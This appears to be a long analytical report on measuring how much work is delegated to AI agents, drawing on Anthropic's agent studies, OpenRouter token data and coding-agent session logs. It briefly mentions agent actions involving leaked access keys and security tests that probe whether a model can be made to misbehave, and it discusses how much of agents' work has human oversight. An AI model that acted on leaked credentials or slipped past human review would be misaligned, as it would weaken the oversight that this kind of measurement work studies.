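Most of the very autonomous work in the table carries little risk, and Anthropic found few clusters that were high in both autonomy and risk. In most of the risky work, the model follows someone's instructions fairly closely. The leaked access keys are the obvious exception. The company believes that many such cases are security tests, in which someone checks whether the model can be made to misbehave. It can't confirm this from the traffic, or tell whether the cryptocurrency trades ever reached a market.

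The scores are better for ranking clusters than for judging any one of them. Anthropic gave Claude no fixed criteria for each level, so a 6 is riskier than a 3 but not necessarily twice as risky. Rare accidents also barely change a cluster's average. If a cluster contained 99 harmless reminders, each scored 1, and one disastrous message scored 10, its average risk would be 1.09. Because Anthropic excludes clusters with too few calls or customers, a dangerous use that only two or three firms had adopted would not appear.

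Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent. The Decoder based its headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, on this result. The result can't support that claim because a sample of tool calls overrepresents long coding jobs. If 10 coding jobs made 30 calls each and 90 customer service jobs made 3 each, coding would account for 300 of the 570 calls, or 53%, but only a tenth of the jobs.

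Computer and mathematical tasks made up 46% of API records in the Economic Index in November, but this figure has the same bias, because a long coding job also leaves many API records. Software is probably the largest single use of agents. The number of agents working in other fields will remain unknown until someone counts jobs or customers.

### Safeguards and human involvement

Anthropic found that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

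The 80% covers protections as different as requiring a person's approval and restricting an agent's permissions, such as letting it read a single folder and change nothing. Restricted permissions limit the damage an agent can do but don't require anyone to watch it. Some safeguards may be in the customer's own systems, where Claude could not see them.

The 73% figure depends on what counts as human involvement. Many API requests contain text that a person wrote even though no person is steering the agent. If a program uses the model to check whether a forum post breaks the rules, for example, the post's author has no control over the process and may not know about it. Claude sometimes misclassified such cases as human involvement, so 73% is an upper bound. As far as the context showed, nobody was involved in at least about 27% of calls. Neither figure accounts for people who check the agent's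 work later.

The 0.8% rate for irreversible actions comes to about 8,000 calls in the sample. Anthropic's example of such an action is an email to a customer. A whole job can be much more likely to include an irreversible action than a single call is. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a job with 10 calls would have about an 8% chance of containing one, and a job with 100 calls about 55%. But they must be concentrated in certain agents, since an agent that answers customers sends emails all day and one that edits code may never send one. The share of jobs with an irreversible step is therefore probably lower than an even spread implies, but Anthropic can't calculate it without linking calls into jobs.

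Judging calls one at a time can also make an action look safer than it is. Suppose the complaints agent saves a draft reply in a shared folder. Anyone could delete the file, so the call is reversible. But if another program sends everything in that folder at five o'clock, saving the draft is in effect the decision to send it. Claude can see the conversation that led up to a call, but not what another program will do with the result.

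Humans appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler or finding unreported security flaws. The lower rate on complex tasks is concerning because they leave more room for errors that are hard to spot.

Anthropic offers two explanations. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom in Claude Code. The company can't test the second explanation for API traffic because it doesn't know how long the people behind the requests have been using agents.

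The labelling errors may also explain part of the gap. Checking a forum post, for example, is a simple task, and the person's words in the post could be mistaken for human involvement. If such errors are more common among simple tasks than complex ones, the true figure for simple tasks is below 87%, and human involvement falls less steeply with complexity than the two percentages suggest.

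## Reasoning tokens, longer prompts and tool calls in router traffic

A router passes requests from many customers to many companies' models, so its records cover a wider mix than Anthropic's API records, which cover only Anthropic's models. OpenRouter, one such router, offered more than 300 models in 2025. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's traffic, most of it from 3 November 2024 to 30 November 2025.

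The study used metadata, which records when each request arrived, which model answered, how many tokens went in and came out, and whether the model called a tool, but not the text itself. Its topic labels come from OpenRouter, which runs about 0.25% of prompts and responses through a Google text classifier. The labels cover customers who agreed to share data in return for lower prices, and they became consistent only in May 2025. The classifier reads at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. An agent's prompt usually opens with standing instructions, so the label may describe those instructions better than the task.

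Three of the five authors work for OpenRouter and two for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an investor in OpenRouter according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Both firms gain if readers believe that agents are taking over. This is a reason to check the conclusions against the token counts, though it gives little reason to doubt the counts themselves.

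### What changed by late 2025

| Measure | Earlier value | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens going through reasoning models | negligible in early 2025 | over 50% |
| Average prompt | about 1,500 tokens | over 6,000 |
| Average completion (the model's output) | about 150 tokens | about 400 |
| Average sequence (prompt plus completion) | under 2,000 tokens in late 2023 | over 5,400 |
| Programming's share of tokens | about 11% in early 2025 | over 50% |

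Prompts grew about fourfold and completions nearly threefold. Aubakirova and colleagues say both increases happened over "the past year", but their chart of prompt length starts in early 2024. The late-2025 averages are also slightly inconsistent. A prompt of 6,000 tokens and a completion of 400 total 6,400, a thousand more than the average sequence length in the table. The figures may come from different weeks. If the sequence length is right, prompts grew a little over threefold.

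The first row counts every token that passes through a reasoning model, including the prompt. Reasoning tokens alone went from nothing to half of all output in about a year, according to Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, in SaaStr's *The Real Data on AI Agents*. The article has no date, but it describes traffic of over a trillion tokens a day, the level OpenRouter reached in late November 2025. At that share, a 400-token completion has 200 tokens that aren't reasoning, only about a third more than the old average of 150, so most of the growth in completion length came from reasoning.

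The table omits tool calls because Aubakirova and colleagues show them only in a chart. The chart shows a rising share of tokens from requests ending in a tool call, but this measure gives long requests more weight. Clark instead counts requests sent to Anthropic's models through OpenRouter, and the share ending in a tool call rose from under 5% to well over 25% in about a year.

### Programming's part

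Programming accounts for most of the growth in prompt length. Requests to write, explain or debug code routinely exceeded 20,000 input tokens, while prompts on other subjects stayed short and grew little. Aubakirova and colleagues describe programming requests as three to four times as long as general-purpose ones. At that ratio, programming would produce half of all tokens if it made up between an eighth and a quarter of requests, depending on whether "general-purpose" means all requests or only non-programming ones.

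The rise in programming from 11% to over half of tokens is less certain than the other trends, because the 11% figure comes from early 2025, before the labels were consistent. Aubakirova and colleagues advise readers to treat all their topic results as describing mid-2025.

Programming's part in the other trends can only be inferred from the models people chose. Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI built for coding, had the most traffic of any reasoning model at the end of the period. In early 2025 most tool-related traffic went through one small OpenAI model and Anthropic's Claude models, and programming and technology made up more than 80% of Claude's tokens. The study does not break down completions or tool calls by topic.

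### Twenty steps of one agent

A model keeps nothing between API requests, so an agent's software resends the standing instructions, earlier exchanges and tool results at every step (HeadTopics, *AIエージェントの利用コストを最大約92％削減できた4つの方法についてOpenRouterが実測データを公開*).

Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds 1,000 tokens of results. The model reads 5,000 tokens on the first step, 6,000 on the second and 24,000 on the twentieth. Over 20 steps that makes

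20 × 5,000 + 1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 19) = 100,000 + 190,000 = 290,000 tokens.

This one job reads as many tokens as about 193 chat requests at the old average length of 1,500 tokens. In general, an agent that starts with *S* tokens and adds *d* at each of *n* steps reads *nS* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so long jobs account for most of the total.

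| Steps | Tokens read | Distinct tokens | Share that is rereading | Equivalent chat requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35,000 | 9,000 | 74% | 23 |
| 10 | 95,000 | 14,000 | 85% | 63 |
| 20 | 290,000 | 24,000 | 92% | 193 |
| 40 | 980,000 | 44,000 | 96% | 653 |

Adding the 20-step job to a week of 193 chat requests changes every one of the study's indicators. The job is a single task, but it accounts for 9% of the requests and half of the tokens. The average prompt rises from 1,500 tokens to about 2,700, and the share of requests ending in a tool call rises from zero to 9%. If the agent runs on a reasoning model and the chats do not, reasoning models now account for half of the tokens.

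The figure of 193 overstates the gap in token use between agents and chats, because chats also resend their history. A five-exchange conversation that starts at 1,500 tokens and grows by 500 with each exchange uses 12,500 tokens in total, and the agent's job uses about 23 times as many. Measured ratios are lower still. According to Exame's *Agentes de IA já consomem 5 vezes mais tokens que humanos* (2026), Anthropic reported in June 2025 that agents used about four times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many.

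Token counts also change when the amount of delegated work stays the same. *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes agents that keep repeating a failed step, using tokens without getting any work done. The post also covers a GitHub prototype that shortens the documents agents keep rereading, in one example from 996 tokens to 480. If a tool like that halved the 5,000 tokens at the start of the 20-step job, the total would fall by 50,000 tokens even though the person had delegated the same work.

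### What prompt caching changes

Most of the 290,000 tokens are text that the model has already processed. With prompt caching, the company running the model stores the results of that processing, reuses them when the next request begins with the same text, and charges less for the repeated part. OpenAI and Anthropic charge 10% of the normal price for cached tokens, Google 25% for its Gemini models and DeepSeek 2%, according to the same blog post.

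The 20-step job contains 24,000 tokens of new text and 266,000 of repeated text. At 10% of the normal price, the repeated text costs as much as 26,600 ordinary tokens, so the job's input costs about as much as 50,600 tokens, or 34 chat requests. It would cost as much as about 20 requests at DeepSeek's rate and about 60 at Google's. These figures exclude the model's output and the fee that some companies charge for storing text in the cache.

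Caching lowers users' bills but doesn't reduce OpenRouter's token totals, which include cached tokens. It may even raise those totals, because users can afford to run agents for longer when rereading context costs less.

Spending is therefore a somewhat better guide than tokens to how much agents are doing, but it also depends on caching, which works only if the beginning of the prompt stays identical between requests. HeadTopics reports that OpenRouter tested this with an invented coding history and sessions of 40 requests each. When the prompt opened with the current time, updated at every request, cache use fell to zero. A developer who sets up prompts this way pays far more for the same delegated job.

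### Reasoning models, tool use and delegation

People cite the OpenRouter data for three different claims. The metadata support them to very different degrees.

The move to reasoning models is well supported, because the records name the model for every request. The cause is less clear. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the move partly to users wanting models that can follow several steps of logic, but they also note that GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 came out during the period. When the newest models all reason, customers add to the trend just by upgrading. Like OpenAI's reasoning-token figures for businesses, the trend doesn't show that people were less involved.

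Tool use has also grown, though by an uncertain amount. Each request that ends in a tool call is recorded, and both the chart and Clark's request counts rise. But Clark says the same model might call a tool 60% of the time at one hosting company and 40% at another, because their software handles tools differently. Customers who switched hosts could therefore raise or lower the share of requests that end in a tool call without changing what they ask for.

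Neither shows that people are delegating more. Tool calls appear in the metadata when a model searches the web during a chat about a news story, and also when someone uses a coding agent, even if they approve each of its 20 steps. A program that sorts a firm's emailed complaints sends one short request with no tools, and perhaps nobody looks at the result. This is delegation, but it looks like a brief chat by the study's measures.

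Together, the trends are still reasonable evidence of delegation. If people were handing jobs to coding agents, one would expect longer prompts, more tool calls and more programming, and no other single change explains all three as easily. Aubakirova and colleagues call their measures proxies and ask readers to treat the results as indicative.

Under the heading "Agentic Inference Is the New Default", they make a stronger claim, that the median request is now part of an agent-like loop. Averages and token shares can't establish anything about the median request. Clark's request counts are more useful. In a 20-step job, 19 requests end in a tool call and the last ends in the report to the user. If 25% of requests end in a tool call and all of them belong to jobs that long, about 26% of requests are part of a loop. If every loop is a single web search followed by an answer, the figure is 50%.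 So at a rate near 25%, the claim would hold only if most of the loops were so short that few people would call them agents. Anthropic's models are also probably above the platform's average for tool use, because they attract more programming.

The claim looks stronger for 2026, at least for some models. In a later SaaStr article, *Agents Just Passed Humans in Token Usage*, Clark describes an unnamed leading model family. About 55% of requests to it offered tools, the model used them 83% of the time, and 46% of completions ended in a tool call. By the same reasoning, at least 48% of requests to those models were part of a loop, and more if many of the loops were short.

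### Agents and humans in 2026

OpenRouter has since tried to distinguish agent use from human use directly. It scores each API key (the code that identifies a customer's software) on seven signals, including how often it calls tools, how many turns it takes and the gaps between requests. It then uses the score to classify the key's use as agentic, mixed or human. Agentic use overtook human use on 6 February 2026. By August, the seven-day averages were 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for humans, or 5.2 times as many for agents.

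This comes closer to delegation than anything in the 2025 study. A person needs time to read a reply before answering, so requests sent seconds apart are decent evidence that nobody is reading in between. But the score also counts tool calls, so a programmer who checks every change her coding agent makes may well be classed as an agent. One API key can also serve both kinds of use. OpenRouter has not published the score's weights, so nobody outside the company can check how often this happens.

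Human use also grew between February and August. Tokens from human keys rose 2.8-fold, compared with 14-fold for agentic keys and, by Tom's Hardware's calculation, 4.7-fold for mixed keys. Agents on this platform have therefore added to direct use rather than displacing it, although the data don't follow individual customers, and new customers could account for some of the human growth.

Longer jobs could account for part of the 14-fold rise in tokens. Doubling the 20-step job to 40 steps multiplies its tokens by 3.4. If typical jobs had doubled in length since February, about four times as many jobs would produce the whole rise.

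The ratio of 5.2 has the same weakness. If an agent's job uses four times as many tokens as a chat, as in Anthropic's 2025 figures, OpenRouter's agents completed about 1.3 jobs for every human chat. If a job uses 15 times as many, they completed about one job for every three chats. Both multiples are plausible, so the token data can't show whether delegated jobs outnumber conversations, even on OpenRouter.

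Caching probably accounts for much of the gap. PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops*, which summarises an a16z newsletter, reports that more than 85% of agents' tokens came from cached prompts and that cached tokens account for nearly all of the relative growth. That share is about what the table above gives for a ten-step job. The blog post cites a lower share, roughly 70%, from OpenRouter's head of insights, Peter Walker, and estimates that agents' bills were about twice those of humans (5.2 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10), or 1.9). With a cached share of 85%, the multiple would be 1.2. Both estimates assume that humans pay full price for all their tokens, which is unlikely, so the true multiple is probably somewhat higher.

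Falling prices also make token use grow faster than spending. Walker writes in OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* that OpenRouter processed about half a trillion tokens a week in January 2025 and 164 trillion a week in late September 2026. Over the same period, the average price of a million tokens fell from $0.77 to $0.14. Token use therefore grew about 330-fold, while spending grew about 60-fold, from roughly $385,000 to $23 million a week. The growth in spending includes customers who moved to OpenRouter from other services.

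### Whether router customers represent the market

OpenRouter is small next to the main suppliers, though Aubakirova and colleagues call it a "representative lens" on how people use these models because it is large and global. The study's announcement, *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), compares OpenRouter's trillion tokens a day with about 8.6 trillion for OpenAI's API. SaaStr puts OpenRouter's share of all AI traffic in 2026 at roughly 1%.

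OpenRouter's share of traffic matters less than who its customers are, since a random 1% of the world's requests would be an excellent sample. Its customers are mostly developers who want to compare models or switch between them. A company that has settled on one supplier has less need for a router, and Tunguz points out in *Model Release Exhaustion* that OpenRouter's rankings exclude traffic on OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's own services. The study's limitations section lists enterprise use and models that companies run on their own machines among its omissions.

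Model choice on OpenRouter differs widely from one estimate of the wider market. In OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026), with data up to 9 September, Chinese companies made eight of the ten most-used models. OpenAI and Nvidia made the other two, so none came from Anthropic or Google. Two of the ten were free versions. PPC Land cites France's competition authority, which estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic held more than 84% of the world market for AI agents. The authority probably did not measure tokens, but a difference in units can hardly explain a gap that wide.

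By late September, models whose weights anyone can download accounted for about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens but only 26% of its spending. Walker says that much everyday work, including individual steps in agents' jobs, has moved to these cheaper models. The customers most willing to run long agent loops may also pay the least per token, in which case agents would make up a larger share of OpenRouter's traffic than of the whole market's. Free offers also distort the data. When xAI gave its models away through some consumer apps in November 2025, the mix of topics in its traffic changed within weeks.

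OpenRouter is much more like Anthropic's API, where coding is about as prominent, than like ChatGPT, where coding is a small part of use. So OpenRouter's trends are better evidence about developers and the software they build than about the public.

Other suppliers' totals confirm that traffic is growing but don't show why. Google's models processed 480 trillion tokens a month in May 2025, 50 times as many as a year earlier, and about 1.3 quadrillion a month by the autumn, according to a16z's *Jevons or Bust*. Those totals aren't broken down by prompt length or tool use, so the growth could simply come from people asking more questions.

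OpenAI's figures for business customers are a useful check because they count only output tokens, not the input that models reread. PPC Land reports that output tokens roughly doubled at the typical firm and grew more than 17-fold from April 2025 at the top tenth of firms. OpenRouter's total can't show this difference, because a few very heavy customers could account for most of its growth.

Surveys, which don't depend on token counts, show a slower change. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, cited by Tom's Hardware, 40% of respondents from large organisations said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. According to PPC Land, KPMG found in August that 49% of the leaders it surveyed had cut back agent projects when running costs exceeded the value they got. Some of those projects will have used many tokens before they were cut back.

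## What coding agents do between human messages

Router records show one request at a time, so they don't show a whole job from the first instruction to the finished result. Companies that make coding agents can trace the whole job because their software links each step to the message that started it. Their session records therefore give the most direct evidence of how much an agent does before a person steps in again.

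### One turn in the terminal

Many programmers run a coding agent in a terminal, a window for typing commands to their computer. Suppose a developer at an online shop types, "Expired discount codes still work at checkout. Fix it and add a test." The agent searches the project for the word "discount" and reads the three files that contain it. One file checks that a discount code exists but doesn't check its expiry date. The agent adds that check, writes a test that tries an expired code, and runs all the shop's tests.

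An older test now fails because the server's clock runs on London winter time, so a code that should last until midnight in Chicago stops working in the early evening. The agent reads the error, switches the check to the shop's time zone and runs the tests again, and they pass. It saves the change as a commit, a labelled entry in the project's history, writes three sentences about what it did, and stops. The turn has ten tool calls and takes perhaps two minutes.

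For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had installed a logging tool called Entire and published the logs. Between human messages, agents usually began by reading and searching, then did the editing and building, and often finished with a version-control command. More than 45% of the 2 million tool calls were commands to the computer, such as listing files or running a program, while only 14% were edits to existing files. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions, the agent also passed at least one task to a subagent, a second agent that works on part of the job.

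### Working on a remote copy

The developer could also send her request to a cloud agent. The service copies the project to a temporary computer in a data centre, where the agent searches, edits and tests the code. Her own files stay unchanged, and she can close her laptop. When the agent finishes, it returns a pull request, a proposed change that shows every altered line. She can then accept or reject it.

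The main difference is what a mistake can damage. If an agent in the terminal deletes the wrong folder, it is gone from her computer. A cloud agent deletes the folder from a copy, so the shop is unaffected unless someone accepts the change or the temporary computer has access to live systems.

Pull requests are public on many projects, so researchers can count them without a vendor's help. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding-agent adoption on the code-sharing site GitHub, reports that one dataset of pull requests shows a sharp increase in those from the coding agents OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. A pull request shows what the agent proposed, but not how long the agent worked or how many messages it needed.

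Those numbers depend partly on how people divide up their work. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes how 19 developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Some tried to hand over the whole task. Others gave the agent one subtask at a time, which would leave several short turns in the records instead of one long one.

### How long a turn lasts

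In its February 2026 study, Anthropic timed turns in Claude Code, including those that ended when the agent asked a question or the user interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January.

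Data from outside the company also show that most turns are short. In SWE-chat, the median Claude Code turn lasts about 20 seconds. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, reports one minute. Zed's *Agent Metrics* covers agents from several companies running in its code editor, but includes only users who agreed to share data.

| Source | Period | Median | 90th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
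|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code | to early 2026 | about 45 seconds | – | over 45 minutes at its peak |
| Baumann and colleagues, Claude Code only | January–September 2026 | about 20 seconds | under 90 seconds | 55 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research (vendor), Claude Code | spring 2026 | 1 minute | – | 94 minutes |
| Zed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Zed's own agent | week of 29 March 2026 | 54.5 seconds | 425 seconds | – |

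Jellyfish's median is less informative than it looks. Jellyfish measures time in whole minutes and adds one minute to every turn, so it can't record a turn shorter than one minute. It also counts idle time, which helps explain the high figure at the upper end of the range.

Figures from the code editor Zed show that turns can get longer without users delegating more. In the three weeks before 29 March, the 90th-percentile turn length for Sonnet 4.6 rose from 294 to 425 seconds. Zed couldn't tell whether the cause was busier servers, a change in how the model handled long material, or something else. GPT-5.4's median turn in the editor over the same period was a little over 30 seconds.

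SWE-chat is useful because it continues after Anthropic's series ends. From January to September 2026, the median barely moved, while the 99.9th percentile went up and down. That doesn't look like the steady climb of late 2025. But the whole dataset has 229,000 prompts from 589 users, so at most about 230 turns lie beyond the 99.9th percentile. With so few turns, a few heavy users could hide a trend or create one.

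### When only the longest turns get longer

One turn in a thousand is longer than the 99.9th percentile. Suppose that out of 100,000 turns, 100 last more than 25 minutes and 40 of those last more than 45. If 60 more turns lasted over 45 minutes, the 99.9th percentile would rise from 25 minutes to 45, even with the other 99,940 turns unchanged.

The rise in Anthropic's data could therefore have happened with almost no change in how most people use the product. But it shows that some people were leaving the agent to work for 45 minutes, and that such turns had become more common. These turns matter despite being few, because each lasts as long as 60 median turns, and a wrong assumption in the first minute can affect everything the agent later builds on it.

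The median turn could have stayed at 45 seconds even if existing users were letting Claude Code run longer, because the tool was gaining users quickly and newcomers give the agent less freedom. Faster models and subagents working in parallel also shorten turns, so people may have handed over larger tasks without waiting any longer for the results.

Anthropic suggests that the dip after mid-January was due in part to the influx of users and to people returning from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, interprets the same chart as showing a dip followed by a rebound when Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

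A long turn may also contain little work. In a small sample of its longest runs, Jellyfish Research found an agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. Another checked something every ten minutes and produced no output. Waiting was also a common reason for long runs on user interfaces and data pipelines, while work on logins and permissions had the least idle time.

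Very long turns probably produced fewer commits per minute of running time than shorter ones, which complicates Jellyfish's claim that they bring more than proportional gains in productivity. The longest 0.1% of turns produced 0.404 commits per turn, about 20 times the 0.020 for turns below the 90th percentile. But they lasted at least 94 minutes, while the median turn lasted one minute.

### The deployment overhang

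Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It notes that the longest turns grew steadily across model releases. If the models' ability had been the only limit, turn length should have jumped with each better model. Anthropic also cites its own staff's use of Claude Code, where the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025 while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

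The best-known part of the argument compares turn length with METR's time horizons, which estimate the longest tasks, measured by how long they take people, that a model completes half the time. Anthropic compared Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours with a 99.9th-percentile turn of about 42 minutes. The gap has since widened. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warns that measurements beyond that are unreliable with its current tasks. Baumann and colleagues similarly compare their 55-minute turn with a 12-hour horizon.

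These comparisons mix two different measures. METR measures tasks by how long they take a human, while turn length measures how long the agent runs. If an agent finished a five-hour human job in 40 minutes, the logs would show a 40-minute turn, even though the user had handed over work at the limit of what Opus 4.5 could do. An agent that waits three hours for a test server looks highly autonomous by turn length, but the wait doesn't count toward METR's measure. Jellyfish Research confuses the two when it uses METR's trend to predict that agents will be able to run for up to four hours on a single task by the end of 2026.

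The measures would differ even if both used human time. METR gives models harder and harder tasks to find the limit of what they can do, while turn length depends on what people happened to need. If a developer wants one button renamed, the agent may finish in 20 seconds even though it could handle a much longer task. METR also sets its threshold at 50% success, in tests with no human interaction and no real consequences. Someone who delegated at that level at work would have to check everything and expect half of it to fail, so staying well below the horizon may be good judgement. Developers in SWE-chat already corrected, rejected or reported problems with the agent's work after about 46% of prompts.

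Anthropic acknowledges that the two metrics aren't directly comparable, but says that together they suggest practice lags behind capability. The staff figures also can't show that the August models would have coped with fewer interventions, because better models arrived between August and December.

Jellyfish separates its data by model, which allows a closer look at model releases. The 99.9th percentile for Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes soon after people began using it, then settled near 90, within the range of 70 to 100 minutes that Opus 4.6 had already reached. Jellyfish presents this as a new model extending how long agents can run. The later figures fit Anthropic's view better, because once the initial experiments were over, people let the newer model run for about as long as the old one.

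A fairer test is to estimate how long a person would need for the tasks that users actually delegate. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) did this for Codex by having a model read requests from a 0.1% sample of individual accounts whose owners allow OpenAI to train on their data, and estimate how long an experienced person would take without AI.

| Individual users with at least one request estimated at | December 2025 | May 2026 |
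|---|---|---|
| over 1 hour of human work | 35.4% | 70.2% |
| over 8 hours of human work | 2.1% | 25.6% |

By this measure, a quarter of the sampled users had asked Codex to do at least one job longer than a working day. The table doesn't show whether Codex completed those jobs. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes the time estimates as directional rather than exact.

The shares also rise when people use Codex more, since each request is another chance to cross the threshold. If 1% of requests are that large, someone who sends 20 has an 18% chance of sending at least one, and someone who sends 100 has a 63% chance. But if all users were alike, each would have to send about 14 times as many requests for heavier use alone to explain the rise from 2.1% to 25.6%. More likely, people also began making larger requests. The first message of a session was more than twice as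 likely as the fourth to request work that would take a person more than an hour.

The best evidence for an overhang comes from comparing users of the same product in different settings. In the week before 11 June 2026, 67.4% of users with business accounts never had two Codex turns running at the same time. Among OpenAI workers the figure was 10.7%, and 28.6% of them had five or more running at once. The median OpenAI employee had Codex turns running for 2.5 hours on 11 June. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours a day, which is possible because the measure adds up overlapping turns.

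Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what the model can do, use would look similar wherever the same model is available. OpenAI's workers have no usage limits, and they get training and tips from colleagues. Most outside users lack some of these advantages. So people delegate more when they have ample access and support, but the study doesn't measure whether the extra work was any good. An overhang requires agents to handle the additional autonomy well, and there is much less evidence that they do.

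### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's June 2026 study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. Each prompt led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average. In about 2% of sessions, the average was over 100 actions per prompt, and in one session in 2,300 it was over 500.

SWE-chat reports a similar average of just under nine tool calls per prompt, based on 2 million calls and 229,000 prompts. Averages like these include turns with no tool calls. In Codex, about 40% of turns in the week before 11 June used no tools, so people also use coding agents just to talk.

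Sources agree much less on the number of turns in a session. SWE-chat averages nearly 13 prompts per session, and Zed averages 7.6 turns. Some of the difference arises because a few very long sessions pull an average above the typical value. SWE-chat also leaves out sessions in which the developer discarded all of the agent's work, because those logs never reach the public project. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) uses a larger collection, but it can't resolve the difference independently because 5,785 of its 20,574 sessions come from SWE-chat.

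Zed treats turns per session as a sign of depth. In Zed's editor, Anthropic's Claude Agent averages 10.6 turns per session, while Zed's own agent averages 5.5. More turns may mean that people trust an agent with longer projects, or that they have to correct it more often.

To find out who directs the work, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each transcript and list the meaningful decisions. The model sorted them into planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, and execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. It then recorded whether the person or Claude made each one. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

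For the discount codes, a classifier might list three planning decisions. The developer decided to reject expired codes and to add a test, and the agent decided that a code expires at midnight in the shop's time zone. The classifier might also list four execution decisions, all made by the agent: which file to change, how to write the check, what the new test should cover, and which tests to run. The developer would then have made 67% of the planning decisions and none of the execution decisions.

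The time-zone decision shows how much these shares depend on judgement. A classifier could reasonably call it execution because it took only one line of code, and then the developer would have made 100% of the planning decisions. The method also gives every decision equal weight, even though customers who shop in the evening would notice the time zone much sooner than the agent's choice of tests.

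There is no automatic record of who made a decision, so Anthropic can't check these labels as directly as it checked whether a session changed any code. It reports that its classifiers agree with a strong reference model on most sessions and that their labels vary with the telemetry in the expected directions. For example, Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

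Agreement on only a majority of sessions is weak evidence that the labels are accurate, and two models can make the same mistakes. Anthropic says that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the gap between 70% and 20% is wide enough that even with many labelling errors, the data would still show that people mostly choose the goal and the agent mostly works out how to reach it.

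### From fixing code to running it

The kind of work people gave Claude Code also changed over those seven months. Anthropic assigned each session to the one activity that best described its purpose. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the other rows.

| Type of work | Whole period | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 26% | 33% | 19% |
| Operating software | 17% | 14% | 21% |
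| Analysing data and writing documents | 13% | about 10% | about 20% |
| Building, testing, planning and other work | 44% | about 43% | about 40% |

People may have asked for more repairs even though the share of sessions spent on fixing fell. If the number of sessions doubled, as the number of users did between January and mid-February alone, 33 repair sessions out of 100 would become 38 out of 200.

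It may not mean less debugging either. When the agent adds a discount feature, runs the tests and fixes its own mistake, the whole session counts as building. A year earlier, the developer might have found the mistake herself and started a new session to fix it. Debugging that the agent now does within a turn no longer appears in this table.

People in management, sales and legal jobs were the fastest-growing groups of users outside software, which helps to explain the growth in documents and analysis. Similarly, knowledge workers make up about 20% of Codex users, and their number is growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex for knowledge work*. Johnston and colleagues found that software work was still the largest part of Codex use among individuals, businesses and OpenAI's own workers.

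The tasks also seem to have become more valuable. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace and found that the average rose by 27% between October and April. It warns against taking the dollar amounts literally, but a consistent error in the prices would cancel out in a comparison between months.

The new mix of tasks makes mistakes harder to contain. When agents operate software, they may deploy it or change its settings, which can affect customers within seconds, whereas a bad edit on a developer's computer affects nobody until she releases it. Mistakes in documents and analyses are harder to detect, because no one can run a test to find out whether a sales report is wrong.

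### Runs that start without a person

The main studies leave out most of the work that agents do with nobody present. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code cover only interactive sessions, and the June study also excludes use inside other companies' editors and software. Johnston and colleagues exclude non-interactive turns from their running times, and Baumann and colleagues remove data that appears to come from bots. Jellyfish's telemetry doesn't record how a run began, so some of its longest turns may be scheduled jobs.

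Leaving these runs out makes people look more involved than they are across all agent work. If the runs were a third of all sessions and nobody made a planning decision during any of them, people's share of planning would fall from 70% to about 47%. But someone wrote the original instruction, perhaps months earlier, so how much of the planning to credit to that person is partly a matter of definition.

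Using scripts to start agents could make runs longer or shorter. A shop could have one script that starts an agent every night to update the shop's software, which might take hours, and another that starts an agent for each new customer email, which might take ten seconds.

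## The same task in a chat window and in an agent product

Session records show how much a coding agent does on its own, but not what the same people would have done in a chat window. If people delegate more in the agent, the reason may be that they bring it different tasks, that it runs on better models, that the product makes it easier to hand over a whole job, or a combination of these.

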